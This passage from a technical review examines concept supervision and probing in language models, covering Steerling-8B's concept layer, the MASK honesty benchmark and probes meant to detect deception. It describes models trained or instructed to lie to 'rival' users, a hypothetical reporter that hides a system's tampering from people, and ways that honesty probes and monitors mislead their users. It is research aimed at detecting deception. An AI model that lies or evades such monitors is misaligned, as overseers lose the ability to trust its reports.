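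Decodability and behaviour often changed at different times. In Pythia-410M, a probe's accuracy at predicting whether the next verb should be singular or plural rose fastest around step 300, while the model's own preference for grammatical sentences rose fastest around step 1,400. The probe eventually reached 93 percent accuracy, but guessing from the last word alone gave 84.7 percent. Pythia-1B's predictions were closest to raw word frequencies at step 128 and then moved away from them, but a probe could still decode word frequency from the activations.

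These models are small, and their concepts are simpler than most of those developers have supervised in larger models. But the results set the standard for comparison. A labelled unit that predicts its concept well shows that the labels made the concept more legible only if it does better than a probe on a similar model trained without the labels.

### A library of over 33,000 concepts

The largest attempt at concept supervision in a language model is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. Its developers, Madsen and colleagues, needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of text, far more than people could label, so they used other language models to generate the labels.

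The researchers split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, most about 150 to 256 tokens long. The language model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B tagged each passage with words and phrases, producing 14 million different tags. An algorithm grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. The researchers discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had Mistral name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model, the annotator, to assign the resulting concepts to new passages, and ran it on the whole training collection of about 11 billion passages.

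The final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 describe a passage's content, 80 describe its tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups, and eight concern AI alignment. Science accounts for 38 percent of the labels. A content label for deception would teach a unit to recognise text about deception, such as a crime novel, rather than to recognise when the model is deceiving someone.

Mistral also rated how well the labels fitted the passages, on a scale from 1 to 5. The annotator's labels averaged 2.94, where 2 means a concept is weakly present and 3 means it is moderately present. Mistral had written the original tags, so its ratings were not independent, but people who rated small samples of the earlier tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

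The researchers tested the concept names separately. They showed people lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, without showing them the label. People found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of cases and judged 17 percent incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the library's names were rated 3.98 on average for how well they fitted the words, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. This is good evidence that the names describe the labelled text, but it doesn't show whether the units in Steerling-8B respond to what the names describe.

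### Splitting a word's score into concepts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. For each position in the text, its main network produces a list of 4,096 activations, h. An ordinary language model would multiply these by a list of weights W_y to get a score for each possible token y. Steerling-8B has a concept layer just before this step, which splits the activations into three parts:

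h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The labelled part is k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, where kᵢ is the predicted probability of concept i and Kᵢ is the direction that the model has learned for it. The unlabelled part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 units that have no labels. The residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, is whatever remains. The score for token y is then

score = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

and the labelled part splits further into one contribution, kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y), for each concept.

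For example, suppose h = (3, 1) and the weights for the word "goal" are (2, 1), which gives a score of 7. The only active concept is "sports", with a probability of 1. The table shows how the score splits with a learned direction for sports, (1, 0), and with an arbitrary direction, (−1, 2).

| Part | Learned direction | Its contribution | Arbitrary direction | Its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
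| Labelled "sports" | (1, 0) | 2 | (−1, 2) | 0 |
| Unlabelled | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| Residual | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | (3, −1.5) | 4.5 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 7 | (3, 1) | 7 |

Both sums are exact because the residual makes up any difference, so an exact sum is not evidence that the sports direction represents sports. Madsen and colleagues note that including the residual makes h̄ identical to h, so the layer does not restrict what reaches the output the way a strict bottleneck does.

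The split does guarantee that changing the "sports" probability from 1 to 0, while leaving the other two parts alone, lowers the score for "goal" by exactly 2. This guarantee covers only the model's last step. It doesn't explain how the main network computed h, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that their method makes the whole model understandable.

Without the residual, a smaller model with about 1.5 billion parameters levelled off at about 31 percent accuracy instead of 36 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short texts. The model needed information that its more than 130,000 labelled and unlabelled units did not capture.

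### How the training shapes each part

Training combines four losses with equal weight:

L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting hidden tokens. L_concept compares the labelled units with the passage labels. Since a label does not say which tokens express the concept, the model first combines its predictions for the hidden tokens in the passage:

k_passage = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − k_T)

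Here k_t is the concept's predicted probability at token t. If one token has a probability of 0.95 and the rest have zero, the passage gets 0.95. But 100 tokens with a probability of 0.03 each give the same result. The label therefore does not determine where in the passage the unit responds, or whether it responds clearly anywhere. This would be a serious limitation for someone trying to find which sentence in an answer was a lie.

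L_rec trains the unlabelled part to match what remains of h after subtracting the directions of the concepts that the labels list. L_indep discourages the unlabelled part from duplicating the labelled one:

L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(M − 1))

where Φ and Ψ contain the labelled and unlabelled parts for M tokens, with their averages subtracted, and d is the number of activations. It is zero when no activation in one part has a linear correlation with any activation in the other. In the original training, both of these losses changed only the unlabelled units. They could not remove extra information from the labelled ones.

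To limit such leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced the predicted labelled part with one built from the passage's actual labels, much as independent training does in image models. They did this every time at first and half the time later on. Phasing out the replacement completely in an experiment on smaller models did not change the benchmark results. However, a five-point rating of how well the concept directions matched their names stayed near 2.6, whereas it rose to about 3.7 when they kept using the actual labels half the time.

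The final model could not depend on this protection, since text in normal use has no labels. The researchers gradually stopped replacing the predictions during a further 150 billion tokens of training, which they call mid-training. The prediction loss could then shape the labelled activations directly, as the task loss does in joint training.

### What the four measures show

Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures of interpretability through the original training, mid-training and a final stage of training to follow instructions.

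| Measure | Original training | Mid-training | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss, rounded to 0.002, is weak evidence that the units can detect their concepts, because nearly every concept is absent from nearly every passage. On new passages, the annotator assigned an average of about eight labels out of 33,732. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002. An AUC for each concept would be much more informative.

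Concept contribution measures how much of a token's score comes from outside the residual:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The formula for concept contribution counts both the labelled and unlabelled parts. In the "goal" example, concept contribution is 4.5/7, or 64 percent, but the labelled concept supplies only 2/7, or 29 percent. So Steerling-8B's concept contribution of 0.876 after mid-training does not mean that labelled concepts account for 88 percent of its predictions.

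The independence loss is also hard to interpret. Halving every number in the unlabelled part would reduce the loss to a quarter of its value without removing any information. As the whitening experiments showed, removing linear correlation can also leave strong nonlinear dependence. Madsen and colleagues defend a linear measure because the output layer is linear. Such a measure is reasonable for separating contributions to a score, but it does not show that the unlabelled units contain nothing about the labelled concepts.

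Mistral rated concept alignment, which is how well the tokens that a concept's direction promotes most match the concept's name. A rating of 3 means that many tokens are off-topic, and 4 means that most are relevant. The average of 3.77 suggests that most directions have roughly the right subject. This rating doesn't measure when the units become active.

### More compute, and its cost

Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with the concept layer, some of them diffusion models and others ordinary next-token models. Compute budgets varied by a factor of about 30, and all four measures improved with more compute in both types. Increasing model size mainly lowered the concept and independence losses, while adding training text mainly improved alignment.

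The researchers then used the trends to predict results for Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of the smaller experiments. They predicted a concept contribution of 0.915 and an alignment of 3.87, both a little above the actual mid-training figures. The independence loss was lower than the predicted 2.157.

These trends are encouraging, but they may partly reflect how little room the smallest models had for the concepts. The library was the same size for every model, so the concept layer's share of the parameters falls from about 89 percent when the main network has 10 million parameters to about 4 percent in Steerling-8B. A larger model has more room to keep 33,732 directions apart, so its scores could improve even if scale did nothing else for interpretability. Longer training did not steadily improve the scores. During Steerling-8B's original training,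 alignment peaked in the first third and then fell, and the independence loss rose sharply in the last third.

The researchers compared models with and without the concept layer to estimate how much the layer reduces language ability. They conclude that the reduction is small and constant across scales. In their fitted curves, loss falls faster with scale in the models with concepts, which they attribute to the crowding in the smallest ones. This is good evidence that the reduction does not grow rapidly, but the comparison does not include an eight-billion-parameter model without the layer, so the exact reduction at that size is unknown.

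Comparisons with other developers' models cannot isolate the effect of concept supervision on benchmark scores, because the training data and compute also differ. After mid-training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Six older open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 percent. After instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 percent on a different set of benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged between 27.9 and 55.4 percent.

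### How legible are Steerling-8B's concepts?

The concepts are clearly located, since a person can look up the unit and direction for any of them. It is less clear whether supervision made them more decodable. Madsen and colleagues trained matching networks with and without the concept layer, so they could have tested this by probing both for the same concepts, but they compared only the networks' prediction loss.

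None of the four measures tests whether a unit is exclusive to its concept. This matters because topics such as "nursing" and "hospital funding" may appear in the same passages, much as some bird attributes occur in the same species.

The directions also affect words unrelated to the concept's name. When the researchers subtracted the direction for "academic and commercial publishing", the scores for publishing words fell as intended, but the scores for "problem" and "breakpoints" rose. They solved this by changing only the scores of words that the direction favours, which makes the control more precise but does not change the direction itself.

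There is better evidence that the model can use its concepts. Madsen and colleagues added concept directions to the activations in earlier layers and had Mistral rate the resulting text from 0 to 2, both for how strongly it expressed the concept and for quality. After the original training, this method scored 1.072 for the concept and 0.972 for quality. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.908 for the concept and 1.588 for quality. For about a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones, the unit stayed near zero however strongly the researchers added its direction.

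In response, they trained the model on such additions, using labels for individual tokens, and the scores rose to 1.247 and 1.064. So a concept layer and passage labels had not been enough to make the concepts reliable controls, even though every contribution to the output was already exact.

The results after instruction training provide little evidence about stability. Three of the four measures held steady or improved, but the concept units had continued to train along with the rest of the model, so they resemble refitted probes rather than frozen ones. A stricter test would freeze the units' weights before instruction training, then apply them to the resulting model on kinds of text absent from the library's documents.

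### Removing concept information from the unlabelled part

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) tried more directly to keep concepts out of the unlabelled units. They gave Llama-3-8B a small set of labelled units and a parallel unlabelled layer, and trained it to generate text. For news articles, the labelled concepts were world, sport, business and technology.

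To stop the unlabelled layer from duplicating the topic, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled layer, while training that layer to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible. The loss for the layer is

L_e = Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability that the classifier gives to concept j. With four topics, the loss is 0 when the classifier is certain and reaches its minimum of −1.39 when every topic has a probability of 0.25.

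The researchers compared models trained with and without this contest. They measured how accurately the labelled units identified the concept in a text. Then they set one unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated text, and used a separate classifier to check whether it expressed that unit's concept. The last column gives the success rate expected if the generated texts were spread evenly over the concepts.

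| Text | Accuracy with / without | Control with / without | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.4% / 96.8% | 82% / 57% | 50% |
| Business reviews | 98.6% / 98.3% | 95% / 69% | 50% |
| News | 94.4% / 94.2% | 85% / 52% | 25% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99.2% / 99.3% | 76% / 21% | 7% |

Without the contest, the labelled units identified the concept just as accurately but had much less control over the text. The Steerling-8B experiments lack this controlled comparison between reading a concept and using it. A version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned only to classify the texts was also about as accurate as the labelled units, so the design mainly changed what the output depended on rather than making these concepts easier to detect.

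A value of 100 may be far outside a unit's normal range, so the test shows that a unit can control the text, but not how much it does so in ordinary use. The contest also removes only what a linear classifier can find. Fluency was mostly unaffected, but for film reviews the generated text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it, rose from 59 to 116.

Sun and colleagues also built a text classifier, whose labels have a different problem. They had ChatGPT list concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews, and used a text-similarity model to score each concept in each text. They then set a concept's score to zero in any text outside the class it was listed for. A positive review that complains about prices would therefore score zero for "overpriced".

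This step raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points, to about the level of an ordinary classifier. The researchers describe it as correcting the concept labels, but it also ties those labels to the task label, much as species-level labels do for birds. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" unit, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. Another language model classified 2,162 of those reviews as clearly complaining about high prices. In the other 564, the unit had determined the prediction without clear evidence of such a complaint, although the checking model may have misclassified some of these.

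Their last example is a chatbot designed with separate pairs of labelled units for detection and control. One pair detects whether a user's request is harmful or harmless, and the other controls whether the reply is toxic or harmless. The detecting units were right 99.96 percent of the time, and setting the controlling units worked in 91 percent of cases. A person reading the detecting units can learn about the user's request, but not how the model will respond to it.

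## What a label for honesty teaches a model or a probe

People can usually tell from the text alone whether a request is harmful or a reply is toxic, so they could check the labels used to train Sun and colleagues' chatbot by reading. Honesty also depends on what the speaker believes, which the text may not show. "The shop is open on Sundays" is a lie if the speaker knows the shop is closed then, but a mistake if they misread the sign.

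A label that marks a language model's statement as honest could stand for at least five properties:

- The statement is true.
- The model represents the statement as true.
- The model does not intend to deceive anyone.
- A person who checked the statement would judge it true.
- The statement follows the model's instructions.

A correct answer to a plain question has all five properties. If the training data contain only such answers and obvious lies, a unit or probe can match every label by tracking any one property, just as a "black wing" unit can match its labels by detecting black heads.

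### Separating honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes to get someone to accept it. A belief that differs from the facts is an inaccuracy. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 percent. A model that believes it was 8 percent and reports 8 percent is inaccurate but honest, while a model that believes the correct figure and reports 4 percent is accurate but lying.

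The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around one checkable fact. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model responds to a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false. It also answers neutral questions about the same fact: the direct question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions.
2. Another language model works out which answer each response commits to. Vague responses count as evasive. If the answers to the neutral questions are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief.
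3. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief to score honesty, and compares the belief with the true answer to score accuracy.

Ren and colleagues avoided openly fictional requests, which might not lead to real attempts to mislead. They also avoided prompts that offered false evidence, because this could change the belief itself.

Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A test that rewards true statements could therefore rate larger models as more honest when they lie more. Part of the negative correlation may arise because larger models gave consistent answers to the neutral questions more often, and the honesty score counts a statement as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief.

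Hand labels matched the automatic procedure's labels in 86.4 percent of 150 sampled cases. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers matched the procedure's labels 83.6 percent of the time. But the procedure doesn't check intent, which they built into the scenarios instead. It also treats the answers a model gives without pressure as the model's beliefs, so a model that tells the same lie with and without pressure counts as honest.

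*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) sets a stricter standard by defining strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to achieve something. This excludes errors and false statements made without that aim. Testing a detector under this definition requires clear examples of honest and deceptive behaviour, and the paper argues that designing such tests is the main obstacle to progress.

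### When people supply the labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described a problem with labels based on human judgement before most of this work began. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond without changing the picture, and the predictor has to account for this tampering to forecast the picture correctly. The designers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Like a concept unit, the reporter learns from labels that people supply.

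People can label only the cases they understand, and two different reporters would match those labels. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. Both give the same answers in training, so they have the same training loss. If the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

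Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people misjudge 1 percent of the training videos, the direct translator disagrees with the labels on that 1 percent, while a perfect human simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches every label.

Christiano and colleagues considered ways to improve the labels, such as having one person plan a trick that would fool an observer and then label the result. A reporter that copies an ordinary observer would get such cases wrong, but one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could devise would still match the labels. That reporter would fail only when the AI system's tampering relied on something people do not understand.

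This is a worst-case argument without experimental evidence. It shows that the labels cannot rule out either reporter, but it does not show which one training would produce. Christiano and colleagues do not think the answer is obvious.

### When the model's own judgement competes with the facts

A probe trained on factually correct labels can still learn to track something other than what the labels describe. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) tested whether probes for correct answers detect correctness or the model's opinion of its own answer. Four models answered questions about mathematics and film actors. Lu selected one right and one wrong answer to each question, then asked the model whether it believed them. Lu took the activations from the end of each answer, before the model saw the follow-up question.

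A small example shows why it is hard to separate whether an answer is right from whether the model endorses it. Suppose a right answer adds 1 to the first activation and a wrong answer subtracts 1. Endorsing the answer adds 2 to the second activation, and rejecting it subtracts 2. The average difference between right, endorsed answers and wrong, rejected ones is then (2, 4). A probe along this direction gives the first group a score of 10 and the second a score of −10, which looks perfect. But it gives a wrong answer that the model endorses a score of 6, and a right answer that the model rejects a score of −6.

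Lu found the same pattern in trained models. In all eight comparisons, a direction fitted to correctness labels in one subject tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected in the other subject. When Lu estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement, the self-judgement direction transferred between subjects in every model, whereas the correctness direction did worse than chance. These tests used only questions that the model sometimes got wrong and judgements it made with high confidence, so they do not show how often the model's judgement conflicts with the right answer in normal use.

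### A truth probe that may track the prescribed answer

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which a model's instructions sometimes require a false answer. The system prompt gives the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for that value. The model is supposed to give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. Each prompt also sets a new code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so the probe cannot rely on which letter the model is about to write.

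When the user is an ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only to ally trials gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". On rival trials the two values are opposites, so the probe's AUC for the truth and its AUC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

Suppose one probe computes 0.6 × truth + 0.4 × prescribed answer, and another uses the same weights the other way round. With an ally, both score 1 when the flag is 1 and 0 when it is 0. With a rival, their scores differ:

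| Flag, when a rival asks | Prescribed answer | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The first has an AUC of 1.0 as a truth probe on rival trials, and the second has an AUC of 0. The researcher could not tell which one they have by adding more ally trials, however many they added.

Jayabahu used rewards to train a Gemma-2-9B model that gave every rival in the evaluation a false answer. In the last layer, probes fitted on ally trials averaged an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial, with the true value as the label, had an AUC of 1.000 in all three runs. The next table compares this model with some of the others. All the AUCs are for the true value on rival trials.

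| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

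Reversing the probe's scores would change the AUC from 0.006 to 0.994, so the probe was still picking up something closely related to the truth. The low AUC therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth. But a monitor that used this probe would have to know when to reverse it. The last two rows also show that a probe fitted on allies does not always follow the prescribed answer. The ambiguity allows either outcome, and we can't predict from it which will occur.

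Jayabahu admits several confounds. The probes fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many training examples, 700 against roughly 350, and the study did not compare probes trained on equal numbers. So it shows that a linear probe could recover the true value, but not how much of the improvement came from separating truth from the prescribed answer. Jayabahu also did not keep these probes' scores on new ally trials, so the study does not establish that a single probe works for both allies and rivals.

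The most important limitation is that the prompt states the flag's value, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tested this with values that the model had to infer by comparing two numbers. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance on inferred values through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, whereas stated values were readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading a computed result. But in a repeat run the model deceived rivals only 54.5 percent of the time, and three attempts to use rewards to train a model to deceive about an inferred value failed. The result for a model that deceives every rival therefore applies only to stated values.

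A probe's accuracy did not mean that its direction could control the model's answers either. In the Gemma model that always deceived rivals, adding the direction fitted on both allies and rivals made at most two answers in 1,000 truthful, at strengths up to 1.35 times the typical size of the activations. In a model instructed to deceive, the direction fitted on allies alone changed the answers more than the direction fitted on both, although it was less accurate at identifying the truth.

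### Refitting can change what a probe measures

In Duan's tests of updated models, refitting a probe recovered most of the accuracy that a frozen probe had lost. Jayabahu found that refitting can also create an apparent loss. The experiment ran the same Llama-3.1-8B model under 15 versions of the system prompt, so the weights never changed. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference prompt and froze it, then fitted a new probe on ally trials under each of the other 14 prompts.

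On rival trials, the frozen probe's AUC was between 0.875 and 1.000, while the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one prompt, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the refitted probe's AUC was 0.080 and the frozen probe's was 0.986. A researcher who used only refitted probes could have concluded that this prompt made the model represent the truth differently, but the frozen probe's result shows that at least one direction still ranked the values correctly.

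Frozen probes can do worse than refitted ones. In the Gemma model trained with rewards, probes fitted on both kinds of trial with stated values fell to an AUC as low as 0.282 when Jayabahu applied them unchanged to inferred values. Probes refitted on the inferred values reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting both results. If they disagree, the researcher needs to find out what each probe is tracking before drawing any conclusion about the model.

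### What models encode without honesty labels

Language models trained on ordinary text can learn to separate true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this happens because false statements tend to appear together. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, about 2.1 percent of the events were certainly false. The chance that two events from the same article were both false was 0.09 percent, about twice what independence would predict. A model that detects one false statement can therefore better predict the next statement.

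The researchers tested the idea on artificial texts that each contained two facts, such as a country's capital and a person's nationality. In a share ρ of the texts, both facts were correct, and in the rest, random words replaced the answers. If there are very many possible answers, a model that can tell which kind of text it is reading saves

H(ρ) = −ρ·log₂ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second answer. The saving is 1 bit when half the texts are true, and only 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. Even with 99 percent true texts, a small network learned a linear encoding of truth. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the truth encoding appeared after about 7,500.

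The mechanism compares the answer in the text with the one the network has stored. In a simplified version, the network adds the stored answer to its activations and subtracts the answer it has read, while a third activation always equals 1. If the two answers match, they cancel and leave (0, 0, 1). If they differ, the result might be (1, −1, 1). Normalisation then divides each vector by its length, which gives (0, 0, 1) and about (0.58, −0.58, 0.58). The third number was 1 in both cases but is now smaller when the answers differ, so it separates true from false whatever the subject. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the linear separation appeared only after normalisation.

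They found related behaviour in Llama-3-8B, although they do not expect a large model to use exactly the same mechanism. The correct ending to a statement was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations along the direction from false to true tended to make the correct ending more likely again.

So a truth direction can exist, and influence predictions, without honesty training. But "true" in this account means the answer the training text gives most often, which for some questions is a popular myth. The direction also represents whether the text so far, including text by other people, is reliable. It does not indicate whether the model intends to deceive.

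Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for individual units instead of directions and found some that encode truthfulness across subjects. Suppressing these units lowered the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw plausible but false answers, and on other benchmarks. Li and colleagues take the drop on the other benchmarks as a sign that the units are not tied to one dataset, but it could also mean that suppressing them damages the models more generally.

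### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. A linear probe could distinguish the "honest" copy's activations from the "dishonest" copy's with an AUC of at least 0.9997. Before fine-tuning, the best AUC for the same two sets of answers ranged from 0.72 to 0.84.

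The near-perfect score is weak evidence of an honesty signal, because the label also identifies which copy produced the activations. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe told them apart with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. The direction that separated these control copies had little in common with the "honesty" direction, which Zolfaghari takes as evidence that the two signals are largely separate. But each pair of fine-tuned copies may differ in its own way, so the "honesty" direction could still reflect a difference between the honest and dishonest copies that is unrelated to honesty.

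Other results are hard to reconcile. In four of the five models, the probe transferred almost perfectly to exam questions on other subjects, but its AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded versions of the original type of question. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the wording, but then the probe should also have failed on the exam questions. If the direction instead identified the copy, the probe should have worked on both sets of questions. Steering did not resolve the conflict, because changes large enough to affect the answers often produced repetitive nonsense.

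Zolfaghari calls the trained behaviour "synthetic dishonesty" and does not claim that the models knew the right answers and suppressed them. So a probe that detects wrong-answer training is not a lie detector, even if it separates the two copies perfectly.

### What an honesty unit would inherit

No one appears to have published a leakage test on a language model with a dedicated honesty unit. The labels that Madsen and colleagues used for Steerling-8B describe passages of text, not the model's own honesty. The consequences for concept supervision are therefore inferred from the work on probes and image models.

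Suppose a developer trains an honesty unit on examples like the ally trials. A unit that tracks the truth and one that tracks the prescribed answer would differ only when the model had a reason to lie. They would have the same concept loss and an AUC of 1.0 on new examples of the same kind. Parisini and colleagues' leakage scores could be zero for both, since either unit could match its label exactly. Correcting either unit could also have the expected effect on answers to allies.

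The prediction loss might even favour a unit that tracks the prescribed answer over one that tracks the truth. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text, and if a character lies to a rival, the next words are false. A unit that tracks the prescribed answer would help predict those words more directly. Concept supervision would spare people from refitting a probe for every prompt, but they would still have to work out what the supervised unit tracks.

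### Training data that would separate the candidates

As with the playing cards, the training examples have to separate properties that usually occur together. The table lists eight kinds of example that would do this in combination.

| Example | True | Model believes it | Checker judges it true | Follows instructions | Meant to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to a plain question | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
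| Sincere mistake | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Instructed lie that happens to be true | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| False line for a character in a story | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Forbidden lie that fools the checker | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Correct answer in a forbidden format | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Correct answer that the checker disbelieves | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
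| True statement chosen to mislead | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A developer who wants a unit for belief would use the second column as the label, and one who wants a unit for deception would use the last. The developer should choose how many examples of each kind to include so that the columns are as uncorrelated as possible. The developer should also keep some kinds of situation out of training, to test whether the unit still follows the column used as its label in those situations.

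Matching the wording of positive and negative examples is useful but not enough. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated their pairs from shared sentence templates so that a probe could not rely on sentence structure. For honesty, some pairs should use exactly the same sentence and change only the facts or the model's beliefs, so that "The flag is 1" can be honest in one example and a lie in the other.

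There is some evidence that better training data help probes. von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier linear probes, which differed mainly in their training data. They added two tests to the one with formatting instructions. In the first, the model played a character who privately believed something false. In the second, a scoring rule and worked examples made the false answer more likely. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. But the researchers had dropped every question that the model normally got wrong, so they could not tell whether a probe was detecting what is true or what the model believes.

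The way researchers build the labels matters as well. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes that learn from true statements placed after either an honest or a dishonest system prompt. The label records which prompt the model received, not whether it lied. With equal numbers of each prompt, Jayabahu calculates that this label agrees with actual lying in a share

½·[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

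of cases, where each d is how often the model lies under that prompt. If it lies 5 percent of the time under the honest prompt and 60 percent under the dishonest one, the label is right in only 77.5 percent of cases.

Facts, instructions and checkers' judgements are fairly easy to record, and MASK's neutral questions give a usable estimate of what the model believes. Intent is much harder to label, because researchers have to infer it from the situation and the model's behaviour. Fitting a probe or unit on both honest and deceptive cases also requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have if they have never caught the model lying.

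## Reading honesty after a model has been trained on an honesty signal

Developers can use labelled examples of honesty and deception both to make a model more honest and to tell whether it is being honest. These aims can conflict. An honesty unit can help detect lies only if its value differs between lies and honest answers. Training that pushes the unit towards its honest value on every answer can remove that difference even if the model still lies.

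Three kinds of training affect honesty at different points in the model. Two are forms of reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-rewarded answers more likely.

| Training | What the signal acts on | Use of honesty labels |
|---|---|---|
| Activation loss | Internal activations | Define the pattern that the activations should match |
| Detector reward | The model's answers | Train a detector that helps to decide which answers earn a reward |
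| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The model's answers | None |

Only the activation loss is strictly concept supervision, because it uses labels to shape chosen activations. The other two still matter for a supervised honesty unit. Developers usually continue to train a language model with rewards, which could change what the unit represents. They may also be tempted to include the unit's readings in the reward.

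### Pushing activations towards an honest pattern

Ren and colleagues tested an activation loss on MASK, their benchmark that compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. The method is called low-rank representation adaptation, or LoRRA. It puts each training input x into two prompts, one that asks for honesty (x⁺) and one that asks for dishonesty (x⁻). The difference between the resulting activations h at a chosen layer is the contrast vector:

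v = h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations for the plain input gives a target:

t = h(x) + αv

where α sets the size of the push. Training then reduces the distance between the model's current activations and t. For example, if the honest prompt gives (2, 2) and the dishonest one (1, 4), the contrast vector is (1, −2). With α = 0.5, an input whose own activations are (1, 2) gets the target (1.5, 1).

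The model's original weights stay fixed. The loss changes only adapters, small sets of extra weights added to earlier layers. The adapters are low-rank, meaning that each is the product of two thin matrices and so has far fewer numbers to train than the matrix it modifies.

LoRRA raised the honesty score, the share of cases in which the model did not lie, by 6.6 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 13.1 for Llama-2-13B. A sentence in the system prompt asking for honest answers raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points, respectively. In the benchmark's main results, these models lied in 21.5 and 24.7 percent of cases. At those rates, LoRRA would have removed about a third of the smaller model's lies and half of the larger one's. Evasive answers do not count as lies, so part of the improvement could come from the models giving more evasive answers.

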